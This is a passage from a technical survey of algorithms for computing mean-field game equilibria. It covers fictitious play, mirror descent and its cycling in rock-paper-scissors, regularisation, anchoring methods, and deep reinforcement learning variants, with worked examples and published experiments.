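3. Σ ρₜ(s, a) zₜ(s, a), with the sum over all t, s and a.

If v is the optimal value function against ρ and z is the loss from each action, the second term is zero. If ρ is also the mean field of a policy, the first term is zero too, and the third equals that policy's exploitability. The function is generally not convex, so a descent method can get stuck at a local minimum where the function is positive.

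Guo and Laurière prove that, when rewards and transitions are smooth functions of a common type, projected gradient descent brings exploitability to zero if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, uses a small enough constant step and sets v and z to match the initial mean field. If that equilibrium is isolated, the run converges to it.

This includes equilibria that repel the other methods, which is not always desirable. In the test game, let Δ be the difference between the two rewards and m the mass on the worse action. With the best choice of v and z, the function equals Δ²/2 if Δ ≤ m, and mΔ − m²/2 otherwise. It is zero at x = 0, 1/3 and 1, and it peaks at x = 1/7 and x = 5/7. Descending this function from x = 0.3 or from the even split leads to the mixed equilibrium, where the reward is only 2/3. The full method updates v and z along with the mean field, so its basins of attraction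 may differ from these.

Guo and Laurière tested MF-OMO on a five-state game about animals that gather for safety. After an initial move, the animals collect rewards over ten steps. When the whole group is in state i, an animal that stays there earns rⁱ per step, and an animal elsewhere earns nothing. They set r¹ = r² = r³ = 1.5 and drew r⁴ and r⁵ at random between 0 and 1, which gives at least three equilibria, with the group in state 1, 2 or 3. For each of these three, they started 20 runs from random points within a given distance of it. The table shows how many runs ended nearest to the targeted equilibrium after 400 iterations.

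| Starting distance | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% |

Of the 240 runs, 235 reduced exploitability to below a thousandth of its initial value. The runs that started farthest from the targeted equilibrium reached it about as often as a random choice among the three equilibria would. Even among those that started closest, roughly three in ten ended elsewhere, so a user who wants a particular equilibrium has to start very close to it.

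The game has other equilibria that the experiment does not target. If the whole group is in state 4, an animal that leaves gets no reward, so staying is optimal even though r⁴ is smaller than 1.5. The same holds for state 5. These equilibria give a total reward of at most 10, compared with 15 for the three targets. The experiment assigns each successful run to the nearest target, so its results would not show whether a run ended in state 4 or 5.

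MF-OMO can also be fast. In Guo and Laurière's comparison on the 50-step epidemic game, only MF-OMO with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable, reduced exploitability to below 1% of its initial value.

### Searching for several equilibria

In small games, one can find every equilibrium. For each nonempty set of actions in a one-shot game with linear rewards, one can require those actions to earn the same and the others to earn no more, then solve the resulting linear conditions. The test game has three such sets, {L}, {R} and {L, R}, and each gives one equilibrium. Guo and Laurière describe the same enumeration for longer games with linear rewards and transitions that do not depend on the crowd. The number of cases grows exponentially, and a one-shot game with 10 actions already has 1,023 sets.

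Otherwise, the practical approach is to run the algorithm from many starting points. If a basin contains a share p of the starting points, n random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, it takes 59 starts to bring this probability below 5%.

Random policies alone are a poor set of starting points. If a program draws the action probabilities independently in each state, the random moves average out in a large game and the resulting population distributions look alike. It helps to add starting policies that send everyone to the same place. In the two-beach-bar game, one such policy per place would reveal all seven equilibria.

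Once the runs have finished, it helps to discard those with high exploitability and group the rest by their mean fields. Policies are less suitable for grouping because they can differ in states that nobody visits. The useful results to report for each group are the mean field, the average reward J(π; M(π)), the exploitability and the number of runs. Shifting a little mass and rerunning the method then tests whether the equilibrium is stable under that method. Magnino and colleagues also recommend showing the equilibrium itself, because runs with similar exploitability can end at different equilibria.

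The number of runs that reach a given equilibrium depends on the method and on how the user draws the starting points, so it does not measure the probability that a real population would end up there.

### Which equilibrium matters

Which equilibrium to compute depends on what the model is for. A planner who can coordinate people should look for the equilibrium with the highest reward and announce it. To predict how an existing population will respond to a small change, it makes more sense to start from its current behaviour and use small steps. Fictitious play should then treat the starting point as the result of many earlier rounds, because otherwise its first rounds can move the population into another equilibrium's basin of attraction. If neither purpose applies, it is more honest to report the range of outcomes than to pick one.

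In 2019, Alekos Cecchin, Paolo Dai Pra, Markus Fischer and Guglielmo Pelino studied which equilibrium a large finite population would reach in a continuous-time game with two states, where players like to be with the majority. The mean-field game has exactly three equilibria. In the N-player game, each player can react to how many others are in each state, and the equilibrium behaviour converges to only one of the three as N grows. The mean-field equations are also the optimality conditions of a single control problem, and when that problem has a unique optimum, the N-player equilibrium converges to it.

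Another approach adds a small random shock that affects all players at once and lets its size go to zero. Some games that have several equilibria without this common noise have only one with it. In 2020, François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom compared three selection rules for a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Letting the common noise vanish and letting a finite population grow selected the same equilibria, but choosing the equilibrium with the lowest cost selected a different one. The equilibrium a planner would prefer may therefore differ from the one a large population reaches by itself.

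Individual mistakes can also select an equilibrium, but often too slowly to matter. Suppose 30 players repeat the test game, each plays a best response to the last round, and each makes a mistake with probability 1%. The group leaves R only if at least 11 players err in the same round, which happens about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds. It leaves L only if at least 21 err, which happens about once in 10³⁵ rounds. The group would therefore spend almost all its time on L in the extremely long run, but if it starts on R, it will stay there for any realistic period.

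## Rock-paper-scissors and other cyclic games

In rock-paper-scissors with payoff w for a win and −c for a loss, the only equilibrium is the uniform distribution over the three actions, but whether the game is monotone depends on w and c. The examples below use (w, c) = (2, 1), where the game is strictly monotone, (1, 1), where it is weakly monotone, and (1, 2), where the monotonicity inequality is reversed.

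Repeated best response and policy iteration are the same method in a one-shot game. In every case they cycle through the three options, with an exploitability of w in each round. They can avoid the cycle only if they start at an exact tie and the program splits ties evenly.

The cycle can be better for players than the equilibrium. In the cycle, everyone draws in every round and earns 0, which is less than the 1/3 they would earn at equilibrium with payoffs (2, 1) but more than the −1/3 they would earn with payoffs (1, 2).

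### Fictitious play

Let m(t) be the reward of the best option against the average mean field, in continuous time. While that option stays the same, the average moves straight towards it. The option earns 0 against itself and rewards are linear, so m shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Nothing jumps when the best response changes, so

m(t) = m(1)/t

in all three cases. The rewards of the three options always add up to w − c, so m can never fall below (w − c)/3, and it equals this value only at equilibrium. The outcome depends on where that floor lies:

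- If w > c, the floor is positive, and the average reaches it in finite time. With payoffs (2, 1) and everyone starting on rock, m(1) = 2 and the average arrives at t = 6.
- If w = c, the floor is 0, and the average approaches the equilibrium without reaching it.
- If w < c, the floor is negative. The best reward tends to 0, which is above the floor, so the average stays away from the equilibrium.

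The discrete algorithm shows the same split in its run lengths, where a *run* is a series of consecutive rounds with the same best response. The table is for a uniform initial policy that stays in the average, with ties going to the first option.

| Payoffs (w, c) | Lengths of successive runs | Exploitability after 100 rounds | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 0.017 | 0.00017 | 0.0000017 |
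| (1, 1) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, … | 0.069 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 4, 10, 22, 46, 94, … | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With payoffs (2, 1), the runs of the same best response stay short and the error falls like 1/k. In the balanced game, the run lengths are the successive odd numbers, so the best response changes after rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Exploitability is then close to 2/(3√k), and each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. So no rate faster than the 1/√k that Perrin and colleagues conjectured can hold for all monotone games.

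### The Shapley triangle

When w < c, the average converges to a triangle around the equilibrium, made up of the mean fields where the best reward is 0. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found the first game in which fictitious play cycles in this way, and Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer analysed such *Shapley triangles* in 1995.

At a corner, two options tie at a reward of 0. Suppose these are rock and paper. Then

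w × (mass on scissors) = c × (mass on paper) and w × (mass on rock) = c × (mass on scissors).

With payoffs (1, 2), scissors has twice as many players as paper, and rock has twice as many as scissors, so the masses on rock, paper and scissors are (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). The best reward is 0 and the average reward is −(4/49 + 2/49 + 8/49) = −2/7, so the exploitability is 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

From this corner the best response is paper, so the average moves towards paper until paper and scissors tie at (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), where the masses on rock and scissors have both halved. In fictitious play, the mass on an option that nobody plays any more shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so halving it takes as many rounds as have already been played. Each side of the triangle therefore doubles the iteration count, and a full lap multiplies it by eight. For other payoffs, the factor per side is c/w. Exploitability varies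 between 0.286 at the corners and 0.321 in the middle of a side.

A program that stops when the mean field hardly moves would wrongly report convergence here. After a million rounds, the average has completed fewer than seven laps and changes by about one part in a million per round, but the exploitability is still 0.32.

The cycles slow down because the weight on each new round shrinks. With a constant weight, as in damped fixed-point iteration, every cycle takes the same time. In 2009, Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins studied players who give recent rounds more weight. They showed that the time average of play often converges even while the players' strategies keep cycling, but its limit can be far from the equilibrium. In symmetric rock-paper-scissors, the limit is the equilibrium only because of the game's symmetry, so this game makes averaging over a cycle look more reliable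 than it is in general.

### Mirror descent orbits the equilibrium

The proof that online mirror descent converges tracks the divergence H from the equilibrium to the current policy. Here the equilibrium is uniform, so

H = −log 3 − ⅓ log(mass on rock × mass on paper × mass on scissors),

and in continuous time

dH/du = −½ (w − c) × (squared distance from the equilibrium).

H falls if w > c and grows if w < c. In the balanced game it is constant, so the product of the three masses never changes and the population circles the equilibrium forever. More generally, Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

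With a finite step size η, the balanced game is worse. One round multiplies the mass on each option a by exp(ηr(a))/Z, where

Z = Σ π(a) exp(ηr(a)), with the sum over the three options.

The three rewards add up to 0, so the product of the masses is divided by Z³. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

Z ≥ exp(η Σ π(a) r(a)) = exp(0) = 1.

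The average reward is 0 because each win is matched by an equal loss. If all three options are in use, Z equals 1 only when they earn the same reward, which happens only at equilibrium. From any other start with all three in use, the product of their masses falls in every round, whatever the step size. With η = 1 and starting masses of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it falls from 0.0313 to 0.0233 in four rounds.

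The product also tends to zero. If it stayed above some positive number, the population would remain in a region where Z exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, and the product would shrink geometrically, contradicting that bound. So the population spirals outward until almost everyone is on one or two options at a time. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that multiplicative weights moves away from such interior equilibria in zero-sum games generally.

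A small step only hides the problem. Near the equilibrium of the balanced game, each round multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²/3).

| Step size η | Rounds per lap | Growth of the distance per lap | Rounds until the distance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.6-fold | 5 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 20% | 417 |
| 0.01 | 1,088 | 1.8% | 41,600 |

When w > c, the pull towards the equilibrium can outweigh this outward drift, but only for small steps. Near the equilibrium, the population approaches it if

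η < 3(w − c)/(w² + wc + c²),

which is 3/7 for payoffs (2, 1). Bounding the change in H in each round shows that any step below two thirds of this limit converges from every start that uses all three options. Convergence is slow when the game is nearly balanced. With payoffs (1.1, 1), the limit is 0.09, and even at the best step size each digit takes about 6,100 rounds.

### What the average still gives

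Mirror descent's latest policy is a softmax of the average past Q-function, with temperature 1/(ηk). In a one-shot game with linear rewards, this average Q-function is the reward against the average mean field, so the average of mirror descent's policies behaves like fictitious play with a softmax whose temperature falls to zero.

In the balanced game, the average policy converges to the equilibrium although the latest policy moves away from it. If the user picks the step size for 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for mirror descent guarantees that the average policy has an exploitability of at most 0.015 after those rounds. The average policy also converges with any small fixed step size η. Once the population spends most of its time near a single option, each switch to the next option adds about η/2 to H, and the time between switches grows in proportion to H/η. This gives an estimated exploitability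 of about 0.58/√k for the average policy after k rounds, which is not proven but is close to the 0.67/√k of fictitious play.

When w < c, the average follows the Shapley triangle, as Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved for the continuous-time version. The run's empirical play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if the steps are small, but no single policy extracted from the run is close to an equilibrium.

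| Method and output | w > c | w = c | w < c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response and policy iteration | Cycle of three | Cycle of three | Cycle of three |
| Fictitious play, average | Converges like 1/k | Converges like 1/√k | Follows the Shapley triangle |
| Mirror descent, latest policy | Converges if η is small enough | Spirals outwards | Spirals outwards |
| Mirror descent, average | Converges if η is small enough | Converges like 1/√k | Follows the Shapley triangle |

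### Experiments with unequal payoffs

Cui and Koeppl use a version of the game in which the uniform policy is not an equilibrium:

r(rock) = 2 × (mass on scissors) − 1 × (mass on paper)

r(paper) = 4 × (mass on rock) − 2 × (mass on scissors)

r(scissors) = 6 × (mass on paper) − 3 × (mass on rock)

Equalising the rewards gives an equilibrium with masses of 26/77, 20/77 and 31/77, or about 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40. The uniform policy has an exploitability of 1/3.

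This game is not monotone, even though each action gains twice as much from a win as it loses from a defeat, as in the monotone game with payoffs (2, 1). Moving a mass d from scissors to rock makes the monotonicity sum d², which is positive. Fictitious play should still work, because r(rock) + r(paper)/2 + r(scissors)/3 equals 1 for every mean field. The best reward therefore never falls below 6/11, the equilibrium reward, and the argument for w > c applies unchanged.

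Yet fictitious play did not converge on this game within 10,000 iterations in Cui and Koeppl's experiments. They say they based the game on Shapley's example, but its payoffs run in the opposite direction. The likely cause of the failure is their version of the algorithm, which averages the best responses into a policy, then averages that policy's mean field with the earlier mean fields before computing the next best response. The second average lags behind the first, so players respond to an outdated mean field.

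A calculation near the equilibrium supports this. It replaces the best response with a softmax response, which multiplies small deviations by a factor g, and measures time by the logarithm of the round number. With one average, deviations change at the rate g − 1. With two, the rates are −1 ± √g. In a congestion game, g is negative and √g is imaginary, so deviations still shrink with two averages. In a cyclic game, g is complex and √g has a positive real part, which grows as the temperature falls. Double averaging becomes unstable when that real part exceeds 1, which happens in this game below a temperature of about 0.7. A single average is stable at every temperature.

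The other variants fit this explanation. Averaging only the policies, which is ordinary fictitious play in a one-step game, found the exact equilibrium. Averaging only the mean fields failed because the program returned the latest best response, which is deterministic. But the mean field follows the same path as in ordinary fictitious play, so a user could have recovered the equilibrium from it.

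Boltzmann iteration, which uses softmax responses without averaging, helps little here. By the same kind of calculation, it converges only above a temperature of about 1.67, where its exploitability is 0.26, not much better than the uniform policy's 0.33. In Cui and Koeppl's experiments, prior descent, which repeatedly replaces the reference policy, reached the exact equilibrium at a fixed temperature using 50 outer rounds of 100 inner iterations each.

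Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a 20-step version of rock-paper-scissors as the example for *MFGLib*, their software library for mean-field games. They ran online mirror descent for 300 iterations with default settings, and again with settings tuned by an automatic search over 50 trials. Exploitability fell faster with the tuned settings.

The longer horizon makes the game no harder for mirror descent. Players can move from any option to any other, so from a uniform start each step is a separate copy of the one-shot game. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − 0.545η + 2.72η², where η is the step size, so the method cannot converge with η above 0.2. At the best step size, about 0.1, 300 rounds shrink a small deviation about 60-fold. Because the range of useful step sizes is narrow, η is worth tuning.

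### A benchmark result that theory does not predict

Magnino and colleagues find that online mirror descent typically has the lowest exploitability in their benchmark, "particularly in cyclic games", and that it is very sensitive to its settings. Their cyclic game is the balanced one, w = c = 1, where the method does not converge with any fixed step size.

The benchmark's initialization and tuning may explain this. Its first policy after the initial one is a softmax of the first Q-function at temperature τ, and each later round adds α times the new Q-function, so the effective step size is α/τ. A high temperature starts the population close to the uniform distribution, which is the equilibrium, and makes the steps so small that the population barely moves away from it. At τ = 100, a difference of 1 between two Q-values shifts the population shares by only about a third of a percentage point.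 With α = 1, the distance from the equilibrium then grows by less than 2% in 1,000 rounds.

Magnino and colleagues select the settings with the lowest average final exploitability over four random seeds, so a search that includes high temperatures would tend to pick such a run. This would also account for the sensitivity. I have not seen this explanation tested, so the result remains unexplained. Comparing exploitability at the second and last rounds would be enough to test it, since in theory the distance from equilibrium should have grown.

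The paper shows the equilibrium that Boltzmann policy iteration finds for this game, but the same symmetry makes the method look more accurate than it usually is. If players can move to any option, it converges to the uniform policy at any temperature above about 0.58, without its usual bias. A cyclic game is a better test if its payoffs are unequal, as in Cui and Koeppl's game, and runs start far from the uniform policy.

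### Regularisation

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a reference policy, which counteracts the rotation. With a uniform reference and small steps, regularised mirror descent is stable near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors if the bonus weight λ exceeds (c − w)/6. For w = 1 and c = 2, this means λ > 1/6. If w ≥ c, any positive λ is enough. The same threshold applies to the temperature in softmax fictitious play, so regularisation can stabilise even the case where all the basic methods fail.

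For weakly monotone games whose transitions do not depend on the crowd, Isobe and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium. If the step size η is below a limit that depends on λ, the reference policy, the horizon and the number of actions, each round multiplies the divergence from that equilibrium by at most 1 − λη/2, so reaching a divergence of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. The difficult part of the proof is that the regularised Q-function can change infinitely fast as a probability approaches zero, and they show that the regulariser keeps the iterates away from that region.

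In some models, the regularised equilibrium is itself the intended solution, because it describes players who make mistakes. In *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) assume that such players are also averse to uncertainty about the initial distribution, and prove that fixed-point iteration and fictitious play converge to the resulting equilibrium.

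### A moving reference policy

In the idealised version that Isobe and colleagues analyse, prior descent reaches the equilibrium of the original game by using the solution of each regularised game as the reference policy for the next. Jensen's inequality explains why this works where mirror descent fails.

Let π be the old reference in the balanced game and π′ the new policy. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

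π′(a) = π(a) exp(ηr′(a)) / Z, with η = 1/λ,

where r′ are the rewards against π′ and not against π. This is a mirror descent step that uses the rewards at its end point. The product of the masses is again divided by Z³. Solving for π and summing over the options gives 1/Z = Σ π′(a) exp(−ηr′(a)), which is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality, because the average of r′ under π′ is 0. So Z is now at most 1, and the product rises in every round until the population reaches the equilibrium.

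Near the equilibrium, ordinary mirror descent multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 + η²/3) each round, while the moving reference divides it by the same factor. At η = 1, the distance grows by 15% per round with ordinary mirror descent and shrinks by 13% with the moving reference.

The drawback is that each round requires solving a game. Isobe and colleagues therefore approximate it with a number of regularised mirror descent steps,

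π(a | s) proportional to σ(a | s)^(λη) π(a | s)^(1 − λη) exp(ηQ(s, a)),

and then replace the reference σ by the latest π. They tested this on a beach bar game with a step size of 0.1. Exploitability kept falling when they updated σ. Their theorems cover the exact outer loop and the inner loop separately, and they leave the convergence rate of the combined algorithm as a conjecture.

If σ changes after every inner step, the exponents cancel and the method is plain mirror descent, which spirals outwards in cyclic games. Near the equilibrium of the balanced game, the inner loop needs roughly √(3/(λη)) steps before the population moves inwards. For λ = η = 0.1, the exact threshold is 18. If the method cycles slowly, a longer inner loop is the first thing to try.

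The moving reference can also help in cases that no theorem for monotone games covers. For example, with payoffs (1, 2) and λ = 1, each exact outer round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by 0.83. This calculation holds only near the equilibrium, but a moving reference is reasonable to try when fictitious play follows a Shapley triangle.

Mirror-prox uses a trial step to approximate the same end-point step with only two evaluations per round. In the balanced game with η = 1, each round multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by 0.88.

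### Anchoring to the starting point

The method of Aydın and colleagues needs neither regularisation nor an inner game. It works on the state-action distributions ρ over the whole horizon and updates them by

ρᵏ⁺¹ = Π[(1 − βₖ) ρᵏ + βₖ ρ⁰ + αₖ r(ρᵏ)],

where r(ρᵏ) is the table of rewards at the current mean field. The projection Π finds the nearest distribution that some policy can produce, which is the quadratic program in each round. The term with ρ⁰ is the *anchor*, which pulls the run back towards its starting point. The weights are

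αₖ = 1/(L√(k + γ)) and βₖ = γ/(k + γ), with γ ≥ 2,

where L bounds how fast the reward table changes with ρ.

Without the anchor, the population would again spiral outwards in the balanced game, because the rewards always push at right angles to the deviation and a straight step tangent to a circle ends outside it. The anchor damps this rotation but also holds the population off the equilibrium by an amount proportional to βₖ/αₖ, which is γL/√(k + γ). The steps and the anchor both shrink, but the anchor shrinks faster, so this error falls to zero as 1/√k.

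In the balanced game with γ = 2, L = √3 and everyone starting on rock, the exploitability of the latest policy is about 1.15/√k for large k. The theorem guarantees only about 100/√k for this run. Aydın and colleagues state their rate for a residual that is zero exactly at equilibria. Exploitability is at most this residual times the largest distance between two feasible distributions, so the same rate applies to it.

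They also prove that the rate cannot be improved for this method. Their example is the left-right congestion game, in which mirror descent with a suitable step size converges geometrically. The anchor slows convergence there because the rewards already push the population towards the equilibrium. The method therefore suits games with a strong cyclic part better than games where crowding dominates. Since the error is proportional to L, it also helps to estimate L for the specific game. The paper's general formula, which multiplies the numbers of states and actions by the rate at which rewards change with the crowd, can greatly overestimate it.

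If a game has several equilibria, the run converges to the one closest to ρ⁰ in Euclidean distance, so the selection is predictable, unlike with the other methods. A user with data on current behaviour can use that behaviour as ρ⁰.

The method does not help when w < c. With payoffs (1, 2), the rewards push the population outwards with a strength of order 1/√k, while the anchor pulls it back with a strength of only order 1/k, so the run leaves the equilibrium.

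## Learning the best response or value function with neural networks

All the methods so far sweep over every state and action, summing over every possible next state. A sweep takes too long if there are too many states for a table, and it cannot run if the transition probabilities are unknown. Reinforcement learning replaces the sums with samples. A simulated player acts in the game, and the program learns from the recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. The outer method stays the same, but its best responses or Q-functions become approximations.

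### From sweeps to samples

A *Q-network* is a neural network that takes the time and the state and returns an estimated Q-value for each action. Training shrinks the squared difference between its estimate for a recorded action and the target

rₜ(s, a, μₜ) + max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′.

This is the backward recursion for the optimal Q-function, with one sampled next state s′ in place of the sum. The *deep Q-network* algorithm (DQN) uses this recursion and computes the targets with an older copy of the network, so that they don't change after every update. Fictitious play can use DQN to find best responses. Mirror descent and policy iteration replace the maximum with the average over the current policy's actions.

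The player does not need to observe the mean field, which affects the samples only through rewards and next states. Because of this effect, samples become outdated when the mean field changes, and the program needs new ones. For example, a reward that a player earned at the bar when it was empty is wrong once the crowd has arrived.

### Averaging networks in fictitious play

Fictitious play needs the average of all past best responses, and averaging the weights of networks does not average their policies, even if the networks differ only in their last layer. Suppose two such networks give an action log-odds of 10 and −1, so they choose it with probabilities of nearly 1 and 0.27. The average probability is 0.63, but averaging the weights gives log-odds of 4.5, which correspond to a probability of 0.99.

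One solution is to store every network and have each player draw one at random and follow it for the whole game. Memory then grows with every round. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, instead train a single network to imitate the stored behaviour, an idea that Johannes Heinrich and David Silver had used for poker. Each round has four steps:

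1. Train a best response to the current mean field with DQN.
2. Play this response and add the visited times, states and actions to a buffer that also holds samples from earlier rounds.
3. Train a policy network π̄ to minimise the average of −log π̄ₜ(a | s) over the buffer.
4. Compute the mean field that π̄ produces.

The loss in step 3 is smallest when π̄ₜ(a | s) equals the share of action a among the buffer's samples from state s at time t. If every round contributes the same number of samples, this share is the occupancy-weighted average that fictitious play requires, so the weights don't have to be computed separately. A full buffer should discard samples at random, because discarding the oldest first would give recent rounds more weight.

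Step 4 also changes the method slightly, in that the next response is computed against a mean field that a policy can produce, even when transitions depend on the population.

### The Munchausen identity

Mirror descent has the same difficulty with its running sum Y, because no simple operation on the weights of several Q-networks gives a network for their sum. But the latest policy already contains the sum. Since πᵏ is the softmax of Yᵏ,

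log πᵏ(a | s) = Yᵏ(s, a) − log Σ exp(Yᵏ(s, c)), with the sum over all actions c,

and the last term is the same for every action. Let τ = 1/η and define

Q̃ᵏ(s, a) = Qᵏ(s, a) + τ log πᵏ(a | s).

Because Yᵏ⁺¹ = Yᵏ + Qᵏ/τ, inserting the first formula into the second gives

Q̃ᵏ(s, a) = τ Yᵏ⁺¹(s, a) − τ log Σ exp(Yᵏ(s, c)).

The softmax ignores terms that are the same for all actions, so the softmax of Q̃ᵏ/τ is exactly πᵏ⁺¹. A program therefore only has to learn Q̃ᵏ, with πᵏ taken from the previous network. Replacing Q by Q̃ − τ log π in the recursion for policy evaluation gives

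Q̃ᵏₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a, μᵏₜ) + τ log πᵏₜ(a | s) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μᵏₜ) πᵏₜ₊₁(a′ | s′) [Q̃ᵏₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − τ log πᵏₜ₊₁(a′ | s′)],

with the sum over s′ and a′. The first logarithm adds the memory of past rounds, and the second removes it from the next state's value, so that it does not count as a reward. Unlike an entropy bonus, the logarithms leave the equilibrium unchanged. Laurière and colleagues call the method Munchausen online mirror descent, after a technique for single-agent learning. The training target printed in their main text has the wrong sign, so an implementation should follow the recursion.

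The identity is exact, but Q̃ has no lower limit. In the one-shot game with rewards 1 and 0 and τ = 1, its value for the worse action is about −k after k rounds. Laurière and colleagues observed numerical instability from such values, even with tables instead of neural networks, so they multiply the first logarithm by a number α between 0 and 1. They show that this is equivalent to mirror descent on a game with an entropy bonus of weight (1 − α)τ, so the fix reintroduces some bias. With α = 0.9 and τ = 1, a one-shot game behaves as if players used a softmax with temperature 0.1.

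### Results on five games

Laurière and colleagues compared both methods with deep versions of repeated best response, policy iteration and Boltzmann iteration. They computed mean fields with exact forward sweeps and exploitability with exact best responses, so errors came only from the learned policies and Q-functions.

| Game | Places | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with social distancing | 2 | 50 | Exploitability fell only with fictitious play and mirror descent |
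| Staying near the average position | 100 | 10 | Both beat the other three methods |
| Spreading out over four rooms | 10 × 10 | 40 | Both beat the other three methods |
| Reaching a target in a maze, where moving costs more in crowded places | 20 × 20 | 100 | Mirror descent beat all the others |
| Three populations chasing each other | 5 × 5 | 10 | Mirror descent was best, then fictitious play |

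Mirror descent did better than fictitious play in all five games. The epidemic result is encouraging because the infection probability depends on the crowd, so the theorems for monotone games do not apply. The chasing game is monotone, although it looks cyclic. One population's gain from another is the other's loss, so these terms cancel in the monotonicity sum, and each population's aversion to its own crowding makes the game monotone.

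The largest of these games has 400 places and 100 time steps, small enough to solve easily with a table. Perolat and colleagues solved games with billions of states by exact sweeps. The experiments therefore support the claim that the two methods tolerate approximation, but they do not test games too large for exact methods. The results for each method also come from its best settings, chosen by a search.

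### How learning errors accumulate

Let ℓᵢ be the *loss* of the learned response in round i, meaning how much less it earns than an exact best response to the same mean field. For one-shot games with a concave potential F, the effect on fictitious play follows from the Frank–Wolfe argument. A round with weight δ now raises F by at least δ(φ − ℓ) − ½Cδ², where φ is the exploitability and C bounds the curvature. Adding up the rounds, the gap to the maximum of F satisfies

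hₖ ≤ [h₀ + Σ ℓᵢ + ½C ln(k+1)] / (k+1), with the sum over rounds 1 to k.

The losses average out instead of accumulating. In the congestion game, a learner that cannot detect reward differences below 0.02 can leave up to 51% of the players on one side, which gives an exploitability of 0.01.

The guarantees are weaker for games without a potential. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (Elie, Pérolat and colleagues, 2019) proves two bounds for monotone games in which players control their movement exactly and the movement cost is smooth and strongly convex. The first bounds exploitability after n rounds by the sum of a term of order 1/n, the average loss, and a constant times the average distance between the mean fields of the learned and exact responses.

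The distance term is hard to bound because reinforcement learning typically guarantees that a policy earns nearly the maximum reward, not that it is close to the best policy. With 51% of players on L in the congestion game, "always left" earns only 0.02 less than "always right", but the whole population goes left under one policy and right under the other.

The second bound replaces this distance with the distance between successive learned responses, but it weights the loss in round i by (i + 1)/n. With a constant loss, the bound grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees convergence only if the losses shrink faster than 1/n. Elie and colleagues consider a tabular learner that needs on the order of 1/ε² steps for an error of ε. Such a learner would need more than 10,000 times as many steps in round 100 as in round 1. The potential-game calculation suggests this requirement is pessimistic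 for many games.

Fictitious play with a deep learner was also tested on a game where players on a circle avoid crowds. Its distance to a known solution of a closely related game shrank over the rounds, although the theorem does not cover the tested game because the players' movement is noisy.

In mirror descent, the running sum of Q-functions also accumulates the errors of the Q̃-networks. After k rounds, the policy is a softmax of the average Q-function plus the average error, at temperature τ/k. Independent errors therefore tend to cancel, but a persistent error acts like a permanent change in the rewards.

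### Policies that observe the population

An equilibrium policy that depends only on time and the player's own state is valid for one starting distribution μ₀. If the population starts elsewhere, the same policy may send players into crowded places. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Laurière and colleagues, 2024) trains a *master policy*, which also takes the current population distribution as input and should be an equilibrium policy from any start. The network receives the distribution as a list of the share of players in each place.

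One method uses the Munchausen identity and trains the network on several starting distributions in every round. Training on them one after another tends to make the network forget the earlier ones, so the method keeps samples from all of them in one buffer and empties it at the start of each round. With small buffers, the network still forgot some starting distributions and exploitability stayed high.

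Their update also differs slightly from mirror descent because it evaluates the next state under the policy the network is currently learning instead of the previous one. Improvements in later decisions therefore reach earlier decisions one round sooner.

The table gives exploitability after 200 rounds for policies with and without the population input. The fictitious play version that takes this input comes from earlier work by Perrin and colleagues.

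| Game | Fictitious play, without | Fictitious play, with | Mirror descent, without | Mirror descent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out in one room | 135.32 | 84.76 | 163.42 | 78.2 |
| Spreading out over four rooms | 146.45 | 72.66 | 159.67 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 40.12 | 61.71 | 22.05 |
| Staying near the average position | 0 | 22.78 | 0 | 8.20 |

The input helps in the first three games, though exploitability remains far from zero. It hurts in the last game. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving in that game is so small that players can all gather at one fixed place wherever they start, so the equilibrium hardly depends on the population. The extra input then only makes the policy harder to learn.

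With common noise, policies also need the population distribution as an input even when the initial distribution is known, because random events make later distributions unpredictable. In *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) trained policies to imitate an equilibrium computed with fictitious play. In three games, policies without the population input could not reproduce the equilibrium dynamics.

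### Continuous spaces

In a continuous space, a crowding penalty often depends on the density at the player's position, but a simulated crowd is a set of points and has no density. The usual remedy replaces each point with a small bell curve, which changes the game. If the crowd forms a bell curve of the same width, smoothing lowers its peak density by 29%, so players underestimate the crowding where it is worst.

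Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, learn the density with a *conditional normalizing flow*. This network transforms a simple random variable, such as a normal one, into a player's position at time t through an invertible map f. The density at x is then

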